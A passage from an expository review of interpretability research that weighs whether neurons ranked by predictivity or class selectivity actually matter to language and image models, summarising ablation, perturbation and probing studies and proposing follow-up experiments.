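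Longer rows could therefore give a ranking an advantage even if the neurons carried no information about the task. The test measures how sensitive the answer is to noise in a neuron, which isn't the same as how much the model relies on that neuron.

Wang and colleagues also didn't match the random neurons to the ranked ones by layer, so part of predictivity's lead could come from which layers its neurons are in. They acknowledge that all their experiments used one model, English text and classification tasks.

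### Replications in RoBERTa and T5

Ackermann and Ohmer repeated part of the experiment in 2023 with RoBERTa-base and the encoder of T5-base, using eight ordinary datasets covering sentiment, paraphrases, ethical judgements and inference. They set neurons to zero instead of adding noise, starting with the most predictive 1% and going up to 15%. T5's activations are much larger than RoBERTa's, so noise of the same size would have affected the two models differently.

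In both models, zeroing the most predictive neurons reduced accuracy much more than zeroing the same number of random neurons. Predictivity's advantage over random order therefore doesn't depend on adding noise or on RoBERTa. The study may also answer the objection about layers, because Ackermann and Ohmer say they ran their predictivity analyses layer by layer. This suggests they zeroed the top share of neurons within each layer. If they drew the random neurons the same way, their baseline was matched by layer.

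The evidence from T5 is weaker than it looks, because most of the model's neurons are inactive for any given input, and zeroing an inactive neuron changes nothing. Ackermann and Ohmer note that many of the randomly chosen neurons would have been inactive anyway. A fairer baseline would draw random neurons from those that are active about as often as the predictive ones.

Ackermann and Ohmer also confirmed that tasks of the same type have similar predictivity rankings. But the rankings for a dataset and its adversarial version were not always similar. The correlations between them were 0.57 to 0.84 in T5 and −0.01 to 0.07 in RoBERTa. A RoBERTa neuron's rank therefore depends on the kind of text used to compute it, even for the same task. Ackermann and Ohmer didn't test an order based on the class selectivity index.

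### Skill neurons in larger models

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga used both activations and empirical gradients to look for skill neurons in language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Their study first appeared in 2024 and was published at the ACL conference in July 2025.

Predictive neurons were easy to find even in a task the models did badly, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Classifiers built from neuron activations were right 82.5% of the time in Llama2-7B and 88.9% in Qwen2.5-7B, while the models' own answers were right 52.4% and 57.4% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The neurons carried much more information about the right answer than the models' answers reflected, so high predictivity in a large model does not by itself show that the model uses a neuron.

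Many different sets of neurons could also perform the same task. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga ranked all 352,256 feed-forward neurons in Llama2-7B by how consistently their estimated effects pointed to the right answer. They divided the list into 5,504 sets of 64 and built a classifier from each. Accuracy fell only gradually down the list, and even the lowest-ranked sets beat guessing. Most tasks needed no more than 256 neurons for the best accuracy, but factual questions and news topics needed between 512 and 8,192.

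With so many informative neurons, a small group at the top of a ranking looks less special. The model might tolerate losing the best ones, or it might not use most of the others. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga tested these skill neurons by building classifiers from them rather than ablating them, so they can't distinguish between these possibilities.

In November 2025, Zhao, Wang and colleagues, including three of the 2022 authors, also tested Qwen 1.5 on a dataset designed to expose shortcuts in inference. Only about ten neurons had a correlation above 0.43 with the type of shortcut. Strongly correlated neurons were again rare, but they did not run a perturbation test.

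### Related tests from 2026

Several studies from 2026 perturbed neurons in order of other scores. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) describes a way to choose training text using neurons that matter for a target task. Setting the 20 selected neurons in each layer to zero lowered performance by 23.5% on average, while doing the same to 20 random neurons in each layer had a negligible effect. Because both sets took 20 neurons from every layer, the result shows that a ranking can beat random order without favoring certain layers.

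*Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) used activations to rank neurons by their relevance to a target task, then compared the effects of removing them in opposite orders. Removing the most relevant neurons first reduced performance on that task almost to zero once 10% of the neurons were gone, while performance on other tasks stayed fairly stable. Removing the least relevant neurons first did the most damage to the other tasks. Both results would be hard to explain if the same neurons mattered for every task.

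*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) also found that task-specific neurons mainly affect their own task. However, the study had already excluded neurons shared between tasks, which would make the remaining ones look more specific.

The choice of score still changes the conclusions in newer models. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English in 17 models. It ranked the neurons by an attribution score (the gradient multiplied by the activation) and by how strongly they respond to a language. The two rankings differed, and only one finding held under both: most models have some language-specific structure in identifiable neurons. The language that structure was specific to, and how clear the effect was, depended on the score.

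These results support the general claim that some rankings find important neurons and others don't. But they don't compare the class selectivity index with predictivity, and the only published experiment that does appears to be in Wang and colleagues' appendix.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would first reproduce the 2022 curves in RoBERTa-base and then change one part of the test at a time. Each explanation for the gap between predictivity and the other orders leads to a different expectation:

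| Explanation | Change to the test | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| GELU makes the selectivity index unreliable | Repeat the comparison in a transformer with ReLU | Selectivity beats random order |
| The scores use different tokens | Compute both scores on the same prompt token | The gap between predictivity and selectivity shrinks |
| Fixed noise favours some neurons | Scale the noise to each neuron's standard deviation | Predictivity's lead over random order shrinks |
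| Predictive neurons are in sensitive layers or have large outgoing weights | Match the random neurons on both | Predictivity's lead over random order shrinks |
| Predictive neurons matter only as a group | Perturb neurons one at a time | Predictivity's lead over random order disappears |

If predictivity identifies neurons that the model relies on, its lead over random order should survive the changes to the noise and the baseline, even when researchers make both at once. Researchers should also repeat the test with activations copied from examples of the other class, which changes the information in a neuron while keeping its activation realistic, and use more than five random orders. With 99 matched random sets, a ranking no better than chance would do the most damage in only 1% of tests.

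*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablates the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and measures the damage only on other tasks, comparing tasks in the same domain with tasks in different domains. Researchers could use this design to separate task-specific neurons from generally important ones. Applied to predictivity and selectivity, it would show whether either ranking finds neurons for a general skill, such as judging sentiment, or only for one dataset.

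Wang and colleagues ruled out perturbing every neuron separately because it would take too much computation, but it may now be practical for a model as small as RoBERTa-base. The model has 36,864 feed-forward neurons and their SST-2 test set has 872 sentences, so testing every neuron on every sentence would take about 32 million runs, or about nine hours at 1,000 sentences a second. Researchers could then compare each neuron's predictivity and selectivity with the measured effect of perturbing it, as Morcos and colleagues did for selectivity.

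Predictivity still needs to be tested in image classifiers. Researchers could train a convolutional network to separate two CIFAR-10 classes, so that the predictivity formula applies without splitting the task. They would average each feature map to get one activation per image, then rank the maps separately by predictivity, selectivity and mutual information. They would ablate the ranked maps one at a time and cumulatively, and compare the effects with those of ablating random maps from the same layers. If predictivity beat random order and selectivity didn't, Wang and colleagues' explanation would hold in the kind of network where the conflict began. If neither did, the difference between image classifiers and language models would be a more likely cause of the conflict.

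## Image classifiers: when removing selective units does little

The 2018 result on selective units came from a wider study of memorisation. Morcos and colleagues expected a network that memorises labels to use more of its units, so that losing any one of them would be more likely to hurt performance. As in their dropout experiment, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster under random ablation than networks trained on the true labels.

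Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 with identical, correct labels, varying only the starting weights, the order of the images and the learning rate. The five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. In another set of 192 networks with varied training settings, the area under the ablation curve had a Spearman correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

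A network that loses little accuracy when random units are removed might still depend on a few particular units. Many earlier studies had singled out units that respond mainly to one class, so Morcos and colleagues tested whether those units matter more than others.

### Ablating one unit at a time

Researchers set each unit in three networks to zero, one at a time, and compared the resulting rise in test loss with the unit's class selectivity index.

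| Network | Correlation between selectivity and damage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.095 | Ablating many of the highly selective units did almost no damage |
| Convolutional, 11 layers, trained on CIFAR-10 | −0.428 | Ablating more selective feature maps tended to do less damage |
| ResNet, 50 layers, trained on ImageNet | Shown only as a plot | Ablating selective feature maps did no more damage than ablating unselective ones |

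The MNIST network had 128 units in each hidden layer. If the correlation of 0.095 comes from a single network of that size, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur by chance about one time in eight. With more than 2,800 feature maps, the CIFAR-10 correlation is far too large to be due to chance.

Selectivity rises with depth and ablations in early layers do more damage, so depth alone could have produced a negative correlation between selectivity and damage. Morcos and colleagues also compared units within each layer to check for this. The negative relationship in the CIFAR-10 network came mostly from the early layers, and in later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated.

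In their last test, Morcos and colleagues compared each filter's selectivity with the L1 norm of its weights, which is the sum of their absolute values. Earlier work on shrinking networks had found that removing filters with larger norms does more damage. They reasoned that if selectivity also predicted damage, it should correlate with the norm. The two were uncorrelated in the ImageNet network and negatively correlated in the CIFAR-10 network.

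This reasoning isn't conclusive. If the damage from ablating a unit were the sum of two independent scores with equal variance, each score would have a correlation of 0.71 with the damage and zero with the other score. The comparison therefore adds little to the evidence from the ablations. It does support Morcos and colleagues' explicit point that some units may well be predictably more important than others, even though selectivity doesn't identify them.

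They also suggested that highly selective units may harm a network, but the ablations are weak evidence for this. Removing a harmful unit should lower the loss, whereas a negative correlation only means that removing highly selective units tends to raise the loss by less than removing less selective ones.

Morcos and colleagues warned that studying selective units, or generating the image that most activates a unit, may mislead researchers about how a network works. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, list three assumptions that such images encourage: that the image is typical of what activates the neuron, that the neuron is responsible for a distinct part of the task, and that its behaviour is typical of the network. They argue that researchers too rarely test assumptions of this kind.

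The 2018 result on class selectivity may not hold for simpler features. Leavitt and Morcos, in their paper on the harm of selectivity, describe a 2018 study by Ukita in which ablating units with high selectivity for edges at a particular angle lowered accuracy more than ablating units with low selectivity for them.

### Overall accuracy and accuracy on each class

Suppose a network sorts images into 100 equally common classes. Ablating unit X lowers the network's accuracy on one class by 30 points and changes nothing else. Ablating unit Y lowers accuracy on every class by 0.3 points.

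| | Unit X ablated | Unit Y ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost on the first class | 30 | 0.3 |
| Points lost on each of the other 99 classes | 0 | 0.3 |
| Points lost overall | 30/100 = 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Largest loss on any class | 30 | 0.3 |

The two units are equally important by overall accuracy, but X is nearly essential if the first class is the one that matters. If removing X also raised accuracy on 30 other classes by one point each, overall accuracy wouldn't fall at all.

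Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) used this distinction to answer Morcos and colleagues in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, to classify photographs into the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet and the 365 scene classes of Places. They removed one unit at a time by setting its weights and bias to zero, then recorded the drop in overall accuracy and the largest drop for any single class. They measured accuracy on held-out images, 50 per class for ImageNet and 200 per class for Places.

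One unit in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. In the three convolutional layers plotted for this network, no single unit's removal lowered overall accuracy by more than 1 point. In the last of these layers, removing any one of more than half the units reduced accuracy on some class by over 10 points.

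The largest accuracy loss among 365 classes will look substantial even if the ablated unit has nothing to do with any particular class. Suppose ablating a unit changes whether the network is right on a random 5% of images, with gains and losses equally common. With 200 images per class, the change in a class's accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and the largest loss among 365 classes would be about 5 points. With 50 images per class and 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, the largest loss would be about 10 points. Losses of 23 or 50 points on Places are well beyond what chance would produce under these assumptions, but a loss of 10 points on an ImageNet class might be due to chance.

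Zhou and colleagues ran a control that helps with this problem. They mixed the units of a layer into an equal number of random combinations, erased one combination and then undid the mixing. Erasing a random combination generally reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class less than removing a single unit did. Overall accuracy also fell less, but the difference was tiny. Information about particular classes is therefore more concentrated in single units than in random combinations of them.

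Zhou and colleagues also removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average across classes, removing five units this way reduced accuracy on that class by about 28 points, and removing ten reduced it by more than 40, while removing random units had a negligible effect. This shows that a class can depend on very few units, but it doesn't test selectivity, because they chose the units by how much removing them reduced accuracy.

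They correlated each unit's selectivity with the accuracy lost when that unit was removed, both overall and on the worst-affected class. Removing more selective units tended to reduce overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but to reduce accuracy on the worst-affected class more. The L1 norm predicted both losses.

Zhou and colleagues describe the link between selectivity and damage to the worst-affected class as particularly strong. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, put the correlation at about −0.22 and call it relatively weak. It is negative because losses of accuracy count as negative numbers. Selectivity therefore accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the ranking by damage. Barrett and colleagues conclude that some highly selective units were critical for individual classes and many were unimportant.

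Selectivity is more useful for predicting which class a unit matters to. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to take a unit's selectivity for every class and predict which class is harmed most when the unit is removed. They trained it on units from three copies of AlexNet, each with different starting weights, and tested it on two other copies. It was right for 38.1% of units, compared with 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes. Always guessing the most common answer would also beat random guessing, but they don't report how accurate that would be. Two other scores worked about as well as selectivity. One measures how closely a unit's activation follows the predicted probability of each class, and the other measures how well the active part of an image matches labelled objects and textures. The two test copies have 256 units each in the tested layer, so the results for the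 three scores differ by only about three units out of 512.

Removing a unit can reduce accuracy most on a class other than the one the unit is selective for, as Leavitt and Morcos note. A unit that detects beds can help the network recognise both youth hostels and bedrooms, and the network may have other ways to recognise the class that activates the unit most.

Training also affects how much a class depends on single units. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing a single unit there did much less damage to any one class, but removing units in the preceding layer did more. The network's overall accuracy was also 2 points lower.

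Zhou and colleagues regard their findings as compatible with the 2018 result. The arithmetic supports this for networks with hundreds of classes, where even a large loss on one class barely changes overall accuracy. But CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a loss of 30 points on one class lowers overall accuracy by 3 points, which would be easy to see. Averaging over classes therefore can't fully explain why ablating selective feature maps did less damage in the CIFAR-10 network, where Morcos and colleagues found their strongest negative correlation.

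Lado and Dobs's 2025 comparison of face selectivity measures in VGG-16 also suggests that selectivity is a poor guide to damage.

### Ablating neurons layer by layer

Ablating units one at a time can miss those that have copies elsewhere in the network, so Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, ablated neurons cumulatively. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, varied the activation function and training method, and averaged each result over 35 or 50 networks.

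They didn't use the class selectivity index. They first reduced each activation to one of two values, active or inactive, which they write as T. They then measured how far the distribution of T for one class differs from its distribution over all images, and took the class with the largest difference:

KL selectivity = max over classes *y* of Σ *p*(*t* | *y*) log₂(*p*(*t* | *y*) / *p*(*t*))

The sum over the two values of T is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The table compares the two scores for a task with ten equally common classes and neurons whose activation is always 0 or 1.

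| The neuron is active for | Class selectivity index | KL selectivity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One class | 1 | 3.32 |
| Five classes | 0.38 | 1 |
| Nine classes | 0.06 | 3.32 |

KL selectivity gives a full score to a neuron that is silent for exactly one class, whereas the class selectivity index ranks such a neuron near the bottom. Amjad and colleagues' results therefore apply to KL selectivity, and a ranking by the class selectivity index might have done worse or better.

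They began by ranking all of a network's neurons together and ablating the lowest-ranked first. If a score tracks importance, this should do less damage than ablating them in random order. In MNIST networks with ReLU, ablating the neurons with the lowest KL selectivity first did slightly less damage than random order, which suggests a mild benefit of selectivity. The advantage disappeared on FashionMNIST, and also on MNIST when they replaced ReLU with the sigmoid, an activation function that maps its input to a value between 0 and 1.

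By contrast, when neurons were ranked by mutual information, ablating the least informative neurons first did more damage than ablating in random order, and far more in networks trained with dropout. In those networks, most first-layer neurons carried less information about the class than any second-layer neuron. Ablating in this order therefore removed almost the whole first layer before reaching the second, and accuracy collapsed.

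Amjad and colleagues then ranked and ablated the neurons of each layer separately. In networks with ReLU and without batch normalization, ablating neurons with high mutual information or high KL selectivity generally did more damage than ablating random neurons from the same layer, and ablating the lowest-ranked neurons generally did less. There were exceptions, such as the second layer of a FashionMNIST network, where ablating neurons with low KL selectivity did more damage than ablating random ones.

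A score can be related to damage in one direction within every layer and in the other direction across the whole network. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Four invented neurons are enough to produce it:

| Neuron | Layer | Selectivity | Points of accuracy lost when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early | 0.1 | 5 |
| 2 | Early | 0.2 | 6 |
| 3 | Late | 0.7 | 1 |
| 4 | Late | 0.8 | 2 |

In each layer, ablating the more selective neuron does more damage. Across all four neurons, Spearman's correlation between selectivity and damage is −0.6.

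Amjad and colleagues argue that this paradox resolves the apparent conflict with Morcos and colleagues. It may explain some of the conflict, but Morcos and colleagues had also compared units within layers and still found no positive relationship in their convolutional networks. Batch normalization, which they used in those networks by default, is a possible reason. Amjad and colleagues found that the link between their own scores and the damage from removing units became unclear in networks trained with batch normalization. The link was also very weak in networks with sigmoid activations.

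Some of the positive relationship may come from inactive neurons. Of the 250 neurons in the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, only about 70 seemed to be active. Ablating those 70 left the network unable to classify anything, while ablating all the others had a negligible effect. Any score that ranks inactive neurons lowest would therefore show a positive relationship, whether or not it distinguishes among the active ones.

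The fourth hidden layer had 500 neurons, many of them duplicates. In such a layer, a neuron can have a high score and still be easy to replace. About 100 of the highest-ranked neurons were enough for full accuracy, but Amjad and colleagues had to ablate about 250 before the network could no longer classify images.

KL selectivity also has a weakness as a way to choose which neurons to keep. If one class is especially easy to recognise, every neuron in a layer might get its score from that class. Many of the top-ranked neurons would then recognise the same class, and perhaps none would separate the other classes.

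### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos took another approach in 2020. They changed how selective a network's units became during training, by adding a term to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy − *α* × μ_SI

Cross-entropy is the usual classification loss, and μ_SI is the network's average selectivity. They compute μ_SI by averaging the class selectivity index over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that wide layers don't dominate. They leave out the output layer, whose units have to be selective because each stands for one class.

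Training minimises the loss, so a negative *α* discourages selectivity and a positive *α* encourages it. With *α* = −1 and an average selectivity of 0.35, the extra term adds 0.35 to the loss. Lowering selectivity to 0.22 reduces that term by 0.13, so the total loss falls as long as cross-entropy rises by less than 0.13.

They tested a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and both a ResNet20 and a network similar to VGG16 on CIFAR-10. They trained 20 copies for each setting. The table shows the effects of lowering selectivity.

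| Network | Usual selectivity | Lowered to | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | No change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | Fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16-like | 0.35 | About 0.07 | Fell by 0.5 points |
| VGG16-like | 0.35 | About 0.03 | Fell by about 1 point |

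All three networks could lose most of their selectivity with little or no drop in accuracy, and ResNet18 became more accurate when its selectivity fell by about a third. But the further ResNet18's selectivity fell below about 0.10, the more accuracy it lost.

Raising selectivity was much more harmful. In ResNet18, the smallest positive *α* tested, 0.1, lowered accuracy significantly, and at *α* = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%. Accuracy fell even faster in ResNet20. Some of ResNet20's units had died, so Leavitt and Morcos repeated the experiment with an activation function that prevents this, but accuracy still fell.

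Under the penalty, units' precision fell along with their selectivity index. A network could lower the index without becoming less selective in any useful sense, for instance by adding a constant to all of a unit's activations. But this wouldn't lower precision, which depends only on which images activate a unit most, so it can't be the full explanation.

A network could also spread its selectivity over combinations of units. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combinations of activations with the highest selectivity. This maximum generally fell as the penalty grew stronger, so training had reduced selectivity and not just moved it into combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed, so networks with unselective units may still have highly selective combinations of units just before the output.

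The effect of the penalty also depended on which layers it was applied to. Lowering selectivity in only the first three layers improved ResNet18 and made little or no difference to ResNet20. Lowering it in the last three made ResNet20 worse and improved ResNet18 by less than half a point, and only when the penalty was weak. The networks evidently need selectivity less in early layers than in late ones.

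These experiments discourage selectivity throughout training, so the other weights can adapt to its absence and the result shows whether a network needs selective units to learn the task. Ablation instead removes a selective unit from a network whose other weights have adapted to its presence, so it measures how well that particular network performs without that unit.

Removing selective units can severely impair a trained network even if it could have learned the task equally well without them. Conversely, removing one selective unit may do nothing because the network has many copies of it, even if the network could never have learned the task without any. Leavitt and Morcos's results therefore don't show that an ordinary network makes no use of its selective units. The penalty affects all units together, so the results also can't show which units in a network matter more than others.

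### Selectivity in the first epoch

To find out why networks develop selectivity if they can do without much of it, Ranadive and colleagues studied the early training of ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. Within each of the network's four modules, which are successive blocks of layers, they ablated units from most to least selective and compared the damage with that from ablating units in random order.

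In the fully trained networks, ablating selective units first did less damage than ablating units in random order in the first three modules, but more damage in the last one. Because both orders removed units from the same module, differences between early and late modules can't explain this pattern. These results support the 2018 finding for most of the network, but they also show that selective units matter more than others near the output.

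Ranadive and colleagues repeated the ablations on copies of the networks saved at different points in training. In the first and third modules, removing selective units did more damage in the early epochs than later; the difference was less clear in the second. Random ablation did about the same damage throughout training. Even in the early epochs, though, removing units at random did more damage in these modules than removing selective ones.

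The strongest evidence that early selectivity matters comes from training with Leavitt and Morcos's penalty. Ranadive and colleagues set *α* to −20 and applied the penalty to the first three modules only. Applying it from the start lowered accuracy substantially, but when they waited five epochs, the network did almost as well as one trained without it. Starting after one epoch was also nearly harmless, so the first epoch seems to be the important one. In ResNet18 and ResNet34, the penalty also did more harm when applied from the start than from epoch five.

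Applying the penalty from the start made little difference at *α* = −1. At *α* = −20, an average selectivity of 0.35 adds 7 to the loss, while guessing at random among 1,000 classes gives a cross-entropy of about 6.9. Early in training, the penalty can therefore add as much to the loss as classification error does. The penalty's strength can't fully explain the damage, because the same penalty did little harm when it began later. A network that has already learned useful features may be better able to withstand it.

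The damage from early suppression wasn't permanent either. When Ranadive and colleagues removed the penalty on selectivity after four epochs, the network caught up after about 20, but when they left it on, the network hadn't recovered after 60. Early selectivity seems to make learning easier, but a network that lacks it can still reach the same accuracy if it is free to become selective later.

Raising selectivity in the early epochs did not help. Even a moderate positive *α*, applied for just one epoch, lowered accuracy.

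Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective units provide a crude shortcut when training begins. They found that early and late layers represented images similarly during the first few epochs, but much less so afterwards. In those first epochs, late layers might be passing on class information from early layers with little further processing. As the network learns to combine simpler features, it would need the shortcut less, and the selective units that remain in its early layers would be left over from the start of training. The similarity between layers fits this account, but Ranadive and colleagues present it as speculation and haven't tested it directly.

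## Predictive neurons that the model does not use

Wang and colleagues' perturbation tests suggest that RoBERTa relies on its most predictive neurons. Studies of other models have found neurons that predict a property well but have little effect on the output. Antverg and Belinkov made the most detailed comparison. They ranked the same neurons in three ways and tested each ranking with probes, then by changing the neurons inside the model.

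### Three rankings of the same neurons

Antverg and Belinkov studied M-BERT and XLM-R, two transformers trained on text in many languages. A neuron here is one of the 768 dimensions of a word's vector in a given layer. They looked for neurons that carry grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender, using nine languages, 13 attributes and layers 2, 7 and 12 of each model. Not every language has every attribute, so this gave 156 configurations per model, each a combination of language, attribute and layer, such as Spanish gender in layer 2.

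The first ranking follows Dalvi and colleagues in using the weights of a linear probe that predicts the attribute from all 768 activations. Neurons with larger absolute weights rank higher. Dalvi and colleagues added two penalties to the probe's training loss. One pushes most weights to zero, which singles out a few neurons, and the other spreads weight over groups of correlated neurons.

The second ranking uses a Gaussian probe, which assumes that activations follow a bell-shaped distribution for each label. Once researchers have fitted the probe to all 768 neurons, they can evaluate it on any subset without training it again. The ranking is greedy. It starts with the neuron that best predicts the attribute alone, then repeatedly adds the neuron that helps most alongside those already chosen. Ranking all the neurons takes about 295,000 evaluations. This method can miss the best pair of neurons,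 because that pair may not include the best single neuron.

Antverg and Belinkov introduced the third ranking, which needs no probe. They average each neuron's activation over the words with each label, then add up the absolute differences between these averages:

score(*i*) = Σ |*q*ᵢ(*z*) − *q*ᵢ(*z*′)|, summed over pairs of labels *z* and *z*′

A neuron that averages 1.2 for singular words and 0.4 for plural ones scores 0.8. A neuron that averages 1, 0.5 and 0 for a language's three genders scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.

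This score favours neurons with large activations. A linear probe can rank neurons differently, because a neuron whose activation changes by 0.01 between labels needs a weight 100 times larger to contribute as much as one whose activation changes by 1. Even so, the linear and probe-free rankings usually shared more neurons with each other than either did with the Gaussian ranking.

### A good probe can hide a poor ranking

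Researchers usually test such a ranking by training a probe on only the top *k* neurons and measuring its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov argue that this mixes up the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. To separate the two, they tested both probes with the same seven rankings: the three above, their reverses, and a random one.

In nearly half of the configurations, every ranking beat random order, and random order beat every reversed ranking. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. In some, given enough neurons, the Gaussian probe was more accurate with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear probe was with its own ranking. In others, few or no informative neurons had bell-shaped activations, and the Gaussian probe did badly. Its accuracy sometimes fell as it received more neurons, even below the accuracy of always guessing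 the most common label. In these configurations, the linear probe did better with random neurons than the Gaussian probe did with the neurons it ranked highest.

The Gaussian probe's successes came partly from memorising words. To measure this, researchers Antverg and Belinkov gave each word a random label and tested whether the probes could learn these labels. A probe that can learn them may also have memorised which words are verbs, rather than finding a neuron that represents verbs. Antverg and Belinkov call the gap between a probe's accuracy on real and random labels its "selectivity", which is unrelated to the class selectivity of a neuron. The linear probe had the larger gap in every configuration once the probes used more than a certain number of neurons.

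A fair test therefore compares rankings using the same probe. In these comparisons, the Gaussian ranking did best for small sets of neurons and the linear ranking did best for large ones, while the probe-free ranking usually did worse than both.

Random neurons can also do well in these tests. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, used linear classifiers to detect parts of speech from neurons in BERT. Average accuracy was 81% with 30 random neurons and 92% with 100. The best ranking they tested reached 95% with 30 neurons and 98% with 100. That ranking came from a linear probe, so the test may have favoured it.

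Fan and colleagues proposed judging a ranking by how much it agrees with others. They compared six methods in pairs, measuring overlap as the number of neurons both methods select divided by the number that at least one selects. The probe-free ranking had the highest average overlap, at 0.27, compared with 0.02 for a random selection. But all six methods use activations to find encoded information, so they could agree on neurons that the model does not use.

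### The sentiment neuron

In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained an LSTM language model on more than 80 million Amazon reviews and found one neuron that strongly predicted whether a review was positive. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text in order and updates a memory as it goes. The "sentiment neuron" became a well-known example of a single neuron with a clear meaning.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested whether a sentiment classifier needs the sentiment neuron. They trained a logistic regression on all of the LSTM's final activations, on all except that neuron's, and on that neuron's alone. The table gives percentage accuracy on four collections of reviews.

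| Neurons available to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

A classifier that uses only the sentiment neuron scores within about three points of one that uses the full set, but removing that neuron lowers the full set's score by at most 0.66 points. Many other neurons evidently carry the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 random neurons each, and most of these classifiers beat the sentiment neuron. When they removed neurons from largest weight to smallest, the last 100 or so still matched it.

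Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the sentiment neuron from the classifier's inputs, not from the language model. The neuron was still active while the LSTM processed each review, and could influence the other neurons that the classifier used. They also retrained the classifier, which let it rely on those other neurons instead. Their result therefore shows that the sentiment neuron is redundant as a source of information, but not whether the LSTM uses it to predict text. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, and Leavitt and Morcos, in their paper on falsifiable research, both cite the result as evidence for a broader claim, that ablating a selective neuron hardly affects a network.

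Later work tested more directly whether models use sentiment information. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* found that a single direction in activation space captures most of this information in a range of models, and that intervening on that direction changes the models' behaviour. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, so a model can depend on sentiment information without depending on any one neuron that carries it.

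### Ablation in a translation model

Before removing neurons from a working LSTM translation model, Dalvi and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify parts of speech from the model's activations, and ranked the neurons by the probe's weights. For English, the probe was 93.5% accurate with all the neurons. When they zeroed the other neurons without retraining the probe, it was 69.8% accurate with the top 10% and 15.8% accurate with the bottom 10%. When they retrained it on the neurons it had left, accuracy rose to 89.1% for the top 10% and 80.6% for the bottom 10%. The gap shrank from 54 points to 8.5, so much of the ranking's apparent advantage came from the fixed weights of the original probe.

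They then zeroed neurons in the translation model itself. For comparison, they used a second ranking that needs no labels. They trained several translation models on different data and ranked each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another model, assuming that neurons that reappear in several models are important. Zeroing the top 50 neurons (2.5%) in this ranking lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with human translations, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5 points.

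Zeroing the neurons that the probes ranked as the best predictors of parts of speech or word meanings did more damage than zeroing the bottom of the cross-model ranking, but less than zeroing the top. Leavitt and Morcos cite the study as finding that neurons selective for linguistic features matter more than less selective ones, which would contradict the sentiment-neuron result. But the test didn't compare against zeroing neurons in a random order, which would be a much harder baseline to beat than the bottom of the cross-model ranking. The test therefore shows that the translation model uses some of the predictive neurons, but not that ranking by predictive power finds used neurons better than chance.

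### Changing a word's grammar

Antverg and Belinkov also tried ablation, but it didn't distinguish their three rankings. In most configurations, they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, without changing the model's predictions. When predictions did change, the new prediction was often punctuation or a common word like "and". In some configurations, a reversed ranking did better than the original.

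They therefore tried to change one attribute of a word while leaving the rest of the word alone. To turn a present-tense verb into a past-tense one, they shifted each of the top *k* neurons towards its average for the past tense:

new *h*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ + *α*ᵢ(*q*ᵢ(past) − *q*ᵢ(present))

The researchers shift each neuron's activation by the difference between its averages for two classes, multiplied by a coefficient *α*ᵢ. They call this translation, in the geometric sense of moving a point. The coefficient is largest for the top-ranked neuron and falls to zero down the ranking. They tried maximum values from 1 to 12 and settled on 8. If the top neuron averages 0.2 for the present tense and 0.5 for the past, changing present to past raises its activation by 8 × 0.3 = 2.4.

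They left the word in the model's input, so a correct prediction reproduces it. If the word is "makes", a prediction of "made" means the intervention changed the tense but kept the verb, while "prepared" means it changed the verb too. Their metric is the share of all predictions that have the correct lemma (the dictionary form of the word) but the wrong value of the attribute. They measured it in English, Spanish and French.

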